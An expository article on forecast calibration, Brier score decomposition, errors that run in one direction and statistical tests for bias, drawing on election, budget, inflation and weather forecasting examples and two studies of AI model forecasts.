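# Calibration and predictable error: how forecasters should correct mistakes that run in one direction

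## Forecasts, errors and calibration

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Statisticians use calibration to judge forecasts of weather, elections and economies, where a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was sensible.

Predictable error is a related subject. Forecasters sometimes err repeatedly in the same direction, as when an agency underestimates the same quantity several years in a row. A forecaster who notices such a pattern can in principle correct for it, but deciding how much to correct is harder, because a short run of errors in one direction can also come from luck.

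### Three forms of forecast

Forecasts commonly take three forms. The first is a single number. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that the unemployment rate will reach 4.6% in 2026. The second is an interval, which is a range together with the probability that it will contain the outcome. CBO also gives a roughly two-thirds chance that the 2026 rate will be between 3.9% and 5.4%. The third is a probability for an event that either happens or does not, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver today.

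For a single number, the error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low and a negative error means it was too high. If the unemployment rate turns out to be 5.0%, the error in CBO's 4.6% forecast is +0.4 percentage points. Hyndman's statistics course, *Forecasting in R*, also subtracts in this order, but many organisations reverse it, as CBO (2026) does in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*. CBO's June 2024 projection of federal revenue for 2025, adjusted for later legislation, was $334 billion too low. CBO records this error as −334, whereas outcome minus forecast gives +334.

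An outcome outside a forecast interval can fall above or below it. CBO's range would have been too low if unemployment were 5.6%, which is above the range, and too high if unemployment were 3.7%, which is below it.

For a probability, statisticians record the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and then subtract as before. A 30% forecast of rain has an error of +0.7 on a wet day and −0.3 on a dry one. The error is zero only if the forecaster states 0% or 100% and is right. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid recommends reading a stated probability as an estimate of that 1 or 0, rather than of the "true" chance of rain that day. He doubted that different forecasters would agree on the true chance. These errors are informative only when many are taken together. If it rains on 30 out of 100 days with a 30% forecast, the thirty errors of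 +0.7 and seventy of −0.3 add up to zero.

### Signed and absolute error

The average signed error keeps the plus and minus signs of the errors, and the average absolute error drops them. Suppose that five forecasts of the day's highest temperature have errors of +3, −1, −4, +2 and 0 degrees. The errors add up to 0, so the average signed error is 0. Their sizes add up to 10, so the average absolute error is 2 degrees. This forecaster is off by two degrees on average, but not consistently in either direction. Another forecaster, with an error of +2 on all five days, would have the same average absolute error but an average signed error of +2. That forecaster could have removed the whole error by adding two degrees to every forecast.

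CBO's record on the federal deficit is closer to the first case. The average absolute error of its projections for 1985 to 2024, made several months before each fiscal year began, was 1.1% of GDP. The average signed error, with 2025 included, was only 0.2% of GDP. CBO overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time, but its underestimates were larger, so the errors largely cancelled.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

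Dawid defines calibration using the example of a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, over a very long record, it rained on about 30% of the days when the stated probability was close to 30%, and likewise for every other value. On a plot of these proportions against the stated probabilities, a well-calibrated forecaster's results lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Similarly, 75% intervals are well calibrated if, in the long run, 75% of them contain the outcome.

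Experienced weather forecasters do fairly well by this standard, according to the research Dawid cites. Political and economic pundits have done much worse. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote figures from the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but 15% came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability, but 12% came true.

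Analysts call the plot a reliability diagram when they draw it from a finite record. The table below is an invented record of 100 daily rain forecasts by a forecaster who used only four probabilities.

| Stated probability | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Observed minus stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% | +20 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
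| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | −20 points |
| All days (average 40%) | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0 |

The diagram has stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point for each of the four probabilities. The points for 10% and 60% fall on the diagonal. The point for 30% is above it, because it rained more often than the forecaster stated, and the point for 90% is below it, because it rained less often. These two departures cancel in the average. The mean stated probability was 40% and it rained on 40 days, so the average signed error is zero. The forecaster is still not well calibrated, because calibration requires the errors to average out at each stated probability.

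The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a real table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the stated probability was 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time. Brier concluded that the stated probabilities had some relation to the weather but that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

The diagram is harder to draw when the forecasts take values like 37% or 62.5% that hardly ever recur. The analyst then has to group neighbouring values into bins, and the picture can depend heavily on the grouping. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 25%, where the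 bin held few forecasts. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins so that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

### Resolution

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 40 of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. But nobody could use them to decide which days to carry an umbrella. Dawid makes the same objection to a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain.

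The missing quality is resolution, which Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005) define in *The Attributes of Forecast Systems* as the ability to distinguish ahead of time between different outcomes. The forecaster in the table has a lot of resolution, since it rained on 10% of the days with the lowest forecast and 70% of the days with the highest.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative, or the reverse. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with weather that alternates between dry and wet days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, and so is a forecast of 0% on every dry day and 100% on every wet day. A forecast of 10% on dry days and 90% on wet days is not calibrated, because it always rains on the 90% days and never on the 10% days, but it is far more informative than the constant 50%.

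Foster and Vohra also prove that a forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology can achieve calibration. Their proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses which days are wet. A forecaster who knew the opponent's odds of choosing a wet day could achieve nearly perfect calibration by stating those odds, rounded to a fixed set of values. The minimax theorem, which covers two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that some randomised forecasting rule does as well without knowing the odds, whatever sequence the opponent chooses. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather, though poor calibration over a long record does count against a forecaster.

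In practice, calibration is easier to repair than resolution. As Toth and colleagues explain, anyone with a long enough record can replace each stated probability with how often the event occurred when that probability was given in the past, provided that neither the weather nor the forecasting system has changed its behaviour. This does not add resolution, which requires better knowledge of the weather. Calibration still matters because users can come to harm if they act on a badly calibrated forecast taken at face value.

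### The Brier score

Forecasters commonly measure both qualities together with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (outcome − stated probability)²

N is the number of forecasts, the outcome is 1 or 0, and Σ means the sum over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. Brier's original version added together the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

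In the table's 60% row, each of the twelve wet days adds 0.4² = 0.16 and each of the eight dry days adds 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 4.8. The rows for 10%, 30% and 90% add 3.6, 5.8 and 5.0. The four rows sum to 19.2, and dividing by 100 days gives a Brier score of 0.192.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* (2017), gives a short derivation:

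Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Write n for the number of days in a row of the table, p for the stated probability, f for the observed frequency in that row and b for the overall frequency of rain, here 0.4. The three parts are:

- Reliability = Σ (n/N)(f − p)² = 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.016
- Resolution = Σ (n/N)(f − b)² = 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.064
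- Uncertainty = b(1 − b) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240

Here Σ runs over the four rows, and 0.016 − 0.064 + 0.240 gives 0.192 again. The name "reliability" is confusing because the term is a penalty for miscalibration, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. On the diagram, it is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of days. Resolution is the same weighted average, but with distances measured from a horizontal line at 40%.

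Siegert shows that each part is also a difference between the scores of real or hypothetical forecasters. Someone who stated 40% every day would score 0.240, which is the uncertainty term. Replacing the table's four stated probabilities with the observed frequencies of 10%, 50%, 60% and 70% would lower the score to 0.176. The gap between 0.240 and 0.176 is the resolution, and the gap between 0.192 and 0.176 is the part due to miscalibration. The miscalibrated forecaster in the table, who scores 0.192, therefore does better than the perfectly calibrated one who always states 40%. Brier's ten real rain forecasts also beat a constant forecast equal to the actual frequency of rain, scoring 0.19 against 0.42 on the doubled scale.

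The split is exact only if all the forecasts in a row have the same value, so binning usually leaves a remainder. Raw Brier scores are also hard to compare across places, because the uncertainty term depends on the events, not the forecaster. Where it rains on 5% of days, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, far better than the forecaster in the table, even though it does nothing to separate rainy days from dry ones.

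The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

Brier wanted a score that rewards honest forecasts because earlier ways of marking weather forecasts tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed to get a better score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. Counting how often the favoured outcome failed to happen does not reward honesty in this way. As Dimitriadis and colleagues point out, that count depends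 only on which side of 50% each probability falls, so a forecaster who believes 55% scores the same by stating 99%.

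## How often a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong

A count of misses is a poor score by itself, but it can be compared with the number of misses the forecaster's probabilities imply. Someone who gives an outcome a 90% chance also gives a 10% chance that it won't happen, so over 20 such forecasts they should expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 misses.

### The expected number of misses

The actual number of misses will vary around two. If the 20 forecasts are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the others, the chance of exactly k misses is C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k forecasts miss.

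| Misses out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12% | 27% | 29% | 19% | 9% | 4% |

A calibrated forecaster therefore has a perfect record only about one time in eight, and four misses are no reason to worry. The rain forecaster in the earlier table stated 90% on 20 days and missed on six. A calibrated forecaster would miss six or more only about 1% of the time.

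When the probabilities differ, the expected number of misses is the sum of each favourite's chance of losing. For favourites at 70%, 80% and 95%, that is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.55 misses. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) applies this to the election forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In 2020 the site forecast 56 contests: the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five congressional districts that award their own electoral votes. Its probabilities implied 5.17 misses, and it had three. If the contests were independent, three or fewer misses would occur 24% of the time, so three misses are no reason to doubt the probabilities.

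### Too few misses

A forecaster can also miss too rarely. Underconfident forecasters state probabilities too close to 50%, or intervals too wide, so they are right more often than they said they would be. Having no misses in 20 forecasts at 90% is weak evidence of underconfidence. Having two or fewer in 100 is much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would do that only about 0.2% of the time if the forecasts were independent. People who rely on underconfident forecasts will pay for precautions they rarely need.

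Forecasters may have reasons to be underconfident. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that forecasters may worry more about an interval missing the outcome than about it being too wide. The researchers had also heard of news editors who did not want to "call the race" early, whatever their model showed.

FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 2018 midterm elections may be an example. RotoValue's blog post *Reviewing the FiveThirtyEight 2018 Election Forecasts* (2018) compares expected and actual upsets in 506 races for Congress and governor. The Classic version of the site's model implied 34.6 upsets, but only 20 occurred. The gap was widest among favourites with a 75% to 95% chance of winning, where the model implied 12 upsets in 85 races and four occurred.

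If the races had been independent, 20 upsets would have been surprisingly few. But the polls were accurate that year, and a shared polling error would have produced more upsets. When the RotoValue blogger moved two points of vote share from every Democrat to the Republican opponent, the number of upsets rose to 30. Moving two points the other way raised it to 32. The blogger concluded that the model probably overstated the uncertainty, but that a single election could not establish this.

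### What a single miss can show

A single miss refutes a forecaster only if the forecaster stated 100%. Otherwise it changes how credible one forecaster is relative to another. Before the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, which left about 71% for Hillary Clinton. Some other forecasts gave Clinton 99%. Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the odds we gave the two forecasters beforehand by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

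0.29 / 0.01 = 29

Trump's victory was therefore 29 times as likely under the 71% forecast as under the 99% forecast. Someone who had thought both forecasts equally credible should now favour the 71% forecast by 29 to 1. Someone who had favoured the 99% forecast by 10 to 1 should now favour the 71% forecast by about 3 to 1.

A Clinton victory would have favoured the 99% forecast by only 0.99/0.71, or about 1.4 to 1. It takes about ten such successes to make up for one miss.

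Sam Wang's site, the Princeton Election Consortium, was one of the confident forecasters. In *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, Novak (2016) used a 1% chance of a Trump victory for Princeton and 18% for FiveThirtyEight, which gave odds of 18 to 1. FiveThirtyEight's final figure was higher, at 29%, and in *Final Projections 2016*, Wang (2016) also gave Clinton 93% under a revised assumption about polling error. Using 29% for FiveThirtyEight and 7% for Princeton lowers the odds to about 4 to 1. Another forecaster, writing later for the Center for Politics, recalled giving Clinton 98%.

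| Forecast | Clinton | Trump | Weight of the miss, compared with a 71% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% | 1 |
| Princeton, revised assumption (Wang) | 93% | 7% | 4 |
| Forecaster at the Center for Politics | 98% | 2% | 15 |
| Princeton, as used by Novak | 99% | 1% | 29 |

These forecasters mostly agreed about who was ahead. According to Votamatic (2016), a forecasting site, every poll-based model's best guess had Clinton winning the same states. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance because it trusted the polls less. The Princeton Election Consortium later admitted that it had set the error shared by all the polls too low, at less than one percentage point, whereas FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points. If a candidate leads by 2.2 points and the polling error follows a normal distribution, raising the standard deviation from one point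 to four lowers the candidate's chance of winning from 99% to 71%.

Counting correct calls would have hidden all this. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* counted 46 states called correctly by Princeton and 45 by FiveThirtyEight. Novak counted five misses for each site and compared that number with each site's probabilities. Five was the most likely number under FiveThirtyEight's probabilities and somewhat high under Princeton's, so the result favoured FiveThirtyEight by a little over 3 to 1.

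### Can anyone refute a 30% forecast?

A forecaster can defend a single 30% forecast whether or not the event happens, so one outcome is weak evidence of calibration. A larger set of forecasts is a better test. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of 200 independent events should expect about 60 to happen, and a calibrated forecaster would nearly always see between 45 and 75. If 100 happen, the forecaster was wrong to say 30%.

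Showing that a forecaster is well calibrated takes a long record, and presidential elections don't provide one. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues give the example of ten independent events, each with a 70% forecast. The standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so anything from five to nine successes is consistent with calibration. A 95% interval for a presidential election should miss about one election in 20, or once in 80 years.

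Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to tell better forecasters from worse ones. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. If the favourite's true chance of winning were 89% in every election, a forecaster who always stated 89% would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of beating one who always stated 85%.

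Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, objected that these calculations use only who won. Forecasters also predict the margin, and correctly predicting a landslide is stronger evidence of skill than a lucky coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues replied that even a forecaster who was right 85% of the time would need 48 years to show that they do better than a coin flip. Gelman answered that this still ignored the margins. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, also argued that several statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in a reasonable time.

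Gelman has the better argument about coin flips, because margins contain information that wins and losses don't. But he agrees with Grimmer and colleagues that accuracy alone can't show which of several reasonable forecasts is best. It can only rule out very bad ones, such as the 99% forecasts for Clinton. Trump's victory alone, for example, favours a 65% forecast for Clinton over a 71% one by only 1.2 to 1.

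### Fifty states are not fifty tests

Forecasters also give a probability for each state, but the fifty state results in an election are far from independent tests. If the polls underestimate a candidate nationally, they will probably do so in most states at once.

Gelman and Morris saw this in their own 2020 election forecasts (*Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, 2020). Most of their 95% intervals for the states contained the result, but they attributed this to luck. All 50 intervals would have contained the result if Joe Biden had done slightly better, and many would have missed it if he had done somewhat worse.

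The 2023 study of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts estimated the correlations between states from how often each pair had voted for the same candidate between 1976 and 2016. If the states were independent, the number that Trump carried in 2020 would have had a standard deviation of 1.79. Allowing for the correlations raised it to 3.66, so the 50 states and the District of Columbia are equivalent to only about 12 independent contests.

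The effect on the number of misses is less predictable. A national swing to Trump makes an upset more likely where he is the underdog but less likely where he is the favourite, so these effects can partly cancel out. They cancel out less when most of the close states have the same favourite.

State results still help to tell forecasts apart. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as the truth, and counted how many elections it took for the states' Brier scores to distinguish it from four rival forecasts. It took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years. When they used the average absolute error in electoral votes instead, it took at least 39 elections, and more than 1,000 for one rival.

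Repeated forecasts of the same race add even less evidence about calibration. FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration graph that used hundreds of thousands of predictions. Gelman and colleagues point out that the graph counted the same races again on every date with a forecast, and that those races took place in only a few election years.

### The score a forecaster should expect

Forecasters can also compare their expected and actual Brier scores. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a probability of p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over all the forecasts is the expected score if the forecaster's probabilities are right. For 20 forecasts at 90%, the expected score is 0.09, which is the score with two misses. The score is 0.01 with no misses and 0.21 with five. A score well above the expected one suggests overconfidence, and a score well below it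 suggests underconfidence.

The rain forecaster's probabilities in the earlier table imply this score:

0.4 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.144

The actual score was 0.192, which is 0.048 worse than the implied score. If the probabilities were right, each forecast's squared error would have a variance of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)². Adding these up for 100 independent days gives a standard deviation of about 0.021 for the average score. The gap is 2.3 standard deviations, which is fairly strong evidence against the probabilities.

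The implied score is only a check. It would make a bad target because a forecaster can match it by always stating 50%, which makes the actual and implied scores both 0.25 whatever happens. The check can also miss errors that run in one direction. Suppose events given 30% happen half the time and events given 70% happen 90% of the time, with equal numbers of each. Every probability is 20 points too low, yet the actual and implied scores are both 0.21, because the forecaster looks overconfident at 30% and equally underconfident at 70%, and these differences cancel in the average.

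### Why measured miscalibration is above zero

A reliability diagram would reveal that error, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will rarely fall exactly on the diagonal. With 20 independent forecasts at 90%, the average absolute difference between the observed frequency and 90% is about 5 percentage points. With 2,000, it is about half a point.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the cause "folding". If the true gap between stated and observed probability is zero, estimates of the gap will fall on both sides of zero. Taking absolute values makes the negative estimates positive, so the average is about 0.8 times the standard error instead of zero. Folding matters much less when the true gap is large, because few estimates have the wrong sign. In one of their examples,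 the average measured size is 0.025 for a true gap of 0.010 and 0.047 for a true gap of 0.045.

Squaring the gaps has a similar effect. The reliability term in the rain forecaster's Brier score was 0.016, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same probabilities would have averaged about 0.006.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the bias using data from 40,830 heart attack patients. They fitted a model that predicts the risk of death within 30 days, then calculated its average absolute calibration error on groups of other patients. The same model's error averaged 13.0 per thousand with 500 patients and 4.4 with 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model's error would have averaged about 12.0 with 500 patients, so an analyst with the small sample could easily have concluded that a good model was poorly calibrated.

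They propose two kinds of correction. In a "plug-in" correction, analysts treat the measured gaps as the true ones, calculate how much folding would inflate them, and subtract that amount. This tends to subtract too little when the true gaps are small. In an "inversion" correction, analysts look for the true gaps that would produce the measured ones on average. Either correction can be applied separately at each point of the calibration curve or to the whole curve.

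Inversion applied to the whole curve removed the most bias in the heart attack data, cutting it from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand for 500 patients. In simulations, it sometimes overcorrected when the model was actually miscalibrated.

The bias also makes comparisons unfair. If two forecasters are equally well calibrated, the one with 50 forecasts will usually look worse than the one with 5,000.

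## Errors that run in one direction, and how to tell them from bad luck

A forecaster can miss exactly as often as expected and still be making a mistake that is easy to correct. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval for the day's highest temperature on fifty days, far enough apart for the errors to be independent. Each interval leaves a 10% chance of a higher temperature and a 10% chance of a lower one. Ten of the fifty temperatures fall outside their intervals, as expected, but all ten are too high.

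If the forecasts had no bias, each miss would be equally likely to fall above or below the forecast. The chance of all ten falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%. The forecasts are almost certainly too low, even though the number of misses is exactly as expected.

This can happen when two faults cancel out. Suppose each interval extends 5 degrees either side of its midpoint, and the actual temperatures average 2.7 degrees above the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 2.7 degrees. About 20% of the temperatures will then be above the interval and only 0.2% below it. The midpoints are too low and the intervals are too wide. If the forecaster added 2.7 degrees to every forecast, only about three temperatures in fifty would fall outside the intervals, so the forecaster could narrow them.

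### Bias, noise and overconfidence

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, define bias, or directional error, as the expected value of the error. Forecasts are biased when that value differs from zero. The average error in a particular record is only an estimate of the bias, because luck also affects the average.

Noise is the variation of the errors around their average. Bias and noise together make up the mean squared error:

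Mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

To see why, we can write each error as b + d, where b is the average error and d is that error's distance from the average. The squared error is b² + 2bd + d². The values of d average zero, so the middle term disappears when we take the mean.

The table shows the split for the two temperature forecasters compared earlier, and for a third who is both biased and noisy.

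| Errors (degrees) | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −1, −4, +2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| +5, +1, −2, +4, +2 | +2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The forecaster in the bottom row could have reduced the mean squared error from 10 to 6 by adding two degrees to every forecast. No constant adjustment would have helped the forecaster in the top row.

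The Brier score is a mean squared error, so it splits in the same way, and a large bias can have a small effect on it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three AI models for the probability of a "Yes" answer to 568 questions from Metaculus. All three gave "Yes" too high a probability on average. GPT-4o's probabilities were too high by an average of 0.118, and its Brier score was 0.183. The squared bias is 0.118² = 0.014, so removing the bias would improve the score by only about 8%.

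A small error in one direction may still matter to the people who use the forecasts. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared wind forecasts from a physics-based system and a machine-learning model. At one day ahead, the physics-based system had the better overall score but seemed to overestimate wind speeds slightly. In a simulated market where wind farms paid a penalty for delivering less power than they had promised, the machine-learning model led to slightly lower costs.

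Forecasters are overconfident when the intervals they give are too narrow for the spread of their errors. A forecaster whose errors vary widely is not overconfident if the intervals are wide enough to match. An overconfident forecaster with no bias might miss on twenty of fifty 80% intervals, instead of the expected ten. About half of those twenty outcomes would fall above the interval and half below.

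Meteorologists often use a rank histogram to tell these faults apart. They run a weather model many times with small variations, sort the resulting temperatures from lowest to highest, and record where the actual temperature falls in the order. After many days, they plot how often it fell in each position. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe the usual reading, in which a slope indicates bias, a U shape too little spread, and a dome too much. But Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, cautions that a U shape can also come from biases that depend on the conditions. For example, if a model is too warm in winter and too cold in summer, the actual temperatures will cluster at both ends.

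### Putting every question on one scale

Question wording can create the same confusion. Suppose a forecaster gives incumbents a 60% chance of winning when they win half the time. In 200 races, half the questions ask whether the incumbent will win and half ask whether the challenger will.

| Question | Races | Stated probability | Observed frequency | Observed minus stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
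| Will the incumbent win? | 100 | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Will the challenger win? | 100 | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| All questions as worded | 200 | 50% on average | 50% | 0 |
| All questions restated for the incumbent | 200 | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

The forecaster overrates incumbents, but the errors look like overconfidence on a reliability diagram of the questions as worded, because the point at 60% is too low and the point at 40% is too high. An analyst might therefore advise the forecaster to move every probability towards 50%. That would work for these questions, but it would hide the reason for the errors. It would also raise the probability for an incumbent given a 45% chance, when that probability should probably go down.

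Forecasters can fix this by restating every question so that "Yes" always favors the same side. A 40% chance for the challenger becomes a 60% chance for the incumbent, and the average error is then −10 percentage points. Real overconfidence still shows up after this change. If incumbents won half their races whether the forecaster gave them 60% or 40%, the restated diagram would still have one point too low, at 60%, and one too high, at 40%.

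For forecasts of technology, a natural scale is whether progress is faster or slower. A "Yes" to "Will a computer pass this test by 2030?" predicts faster progress than a "Yes" to "Will this test remain unpassed until 2030?", so the analyst should reverse one of the questions. The lean towards "Yes" that Spiro measured does not show whether the models expected technology to advance too quickly, since "Yes" does not always mean faster progress. Analysts should also choose the scale before they look at the errors, because otherwise they could choose each question's direction to make almost any record look biased.

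### The sign test and the t-test

Once analysts have signed every error by the same rule, they can test whether the errors lean to one side more than luck would explain. The sign test uses only the signs of the errors. If forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, and the errors are independent, the signs behave like fair coin flips.

| Errors on the same side | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 or more of 10 | 9 or more of 10 | 10 of 10 |
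|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with no bias | 6% | 3% | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |

Five errors in a row on the same side are therefore not very surprising. They fall short of the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

In the temperature example, a sign test on the ten misses alone would ignore most of the evidence, because the other forty temperatures were also above or below the midpoints of their intervals. With the bias described, about 42 of the fifty temperatures would be above their midpoints. An unbiased forecaster would get a result that lopsided about once in a million records.

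The t-test also uses the sizes of the errors. It divides the average error by its standard error, which is the amount by which the average would typically vary through luck:

t = average error / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of errors. For example, the ten errors +4, +1, +3, −1, +2, +5, −2, +3, +1 and +4 have an average of +2 and a standard deviation of 2.26, so the standard error is 0.71 and t is 2.8. An unbiased forecaster would get a value at least that far from zero about 2% of the time. The sign test gives 11% for the same record, because it uses only the count of positive errors, eight out of ten, and not the small size of the two negative ones.

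The t-test is usually better than the sign test at finding a bias, but a single enormous error can distort it. The tests can also disagree when outcomes are skewed, meaning that surprises are larger on one side than the other. For CBO's deficit projections, a sign test would find more evidence of bias than a t-test, because underestimates were less frequent but larger than overestimates.

The simple sign test doesn't work for probabilities, because even a calibrated forecaster who states 30% has a negative error 70% of the time. The analyst can instead compare the number of events that happened with the number the probabilities imply. In the incumbent example, the forecaster expected 200 × 0.6 = 120 wins, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 6.9. The actual number was 100, which is 2.9 standard deviations too few. A t-test is also reasonable when there are many questions. GPT-4o's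 average error in Spiro's data was nearly seven standard errors from zero, if the questions were independent.

Either test can miss biases that cancel out. In Seong and Lee's study of the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2024, the 25 forecasts made three quarters ahead had an average error of −0.30 percentage points. The t-test showed no sign of bias, because unbiased forecasts would have an average error at least that far from zero 52% of the time by luck.

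Seong and Lee then divided the forecasts according to whether inflation was above or below the Bank's target at the time. The forecasts were too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above. In each case, luck would produce a bias that strong in that direction only 2% or 3% of the time. The Bank seems to have expected inflation to return to the target sooner than it did.

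The evidence is modest, with only 15 forecasts in one group and 10 in the other. The same pattern appeared one quarter ahead but not four quarters ahead, where we might expect a pull towards the target to be stronger. But Seong and Lee had a reason to choose this division, and they defined the groups by conditions at the time of the forecast. Having a reason matters because testing twenty arbitrary divisions of an unbiased record would give a 64% chance of at least one result below the 5% threshold, if the tests were independent.

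### The effective number of forecasts

The simple versions of both tests treat the errors as independent, but forecast errors often have a common cause. A recession that nobody expected will spoil forecasts of employment, tax revenue and house prices together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources can be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If there are n errors of equal variance and every pair has a correlation of r, the effective number is:

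n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of the average error. If each error has a variance of v, the average of n independent errors has a variance of v/n. A correlation of r between each pair of errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, because shared error does not cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance.

| Number of errors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
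|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent errors. Adding more forecasts barely helps, because the effective number of independent errors can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Even weak correlation matters when there are many forecasts. In 2020, the 50 states and the District of Columbia were equivalent to about 12 independent contests, which would take an average correlation of only about 0.06.

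Correlation between errors can change the result of a test. If ten errors follow a normal distribution and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all ten have the same sign is 2/11, or 18%, compared with 0.2% if they were independent. In the t-test example, the same correlation would reduce t from 2.8 to about 0.8, which is too small to be evidence of bias.

The analyst can't estimate this correlation from ten errors on one occasion, because a bias and a one-off shared error would both move all ten in the same direction. Telling them apart requires errors from several occasions. For example, fifty state polls that are all too low in one election are weak evidence that polls will be too low in the next.

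Repeated answers to the same question are an extreme case of error that runs in one direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 AI models to 529 questions about quantities that are hard to know exactly. When the same model answered the same question twice, the two errors typically had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers counted as about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of their answers would count as about 1.7 independent ones.

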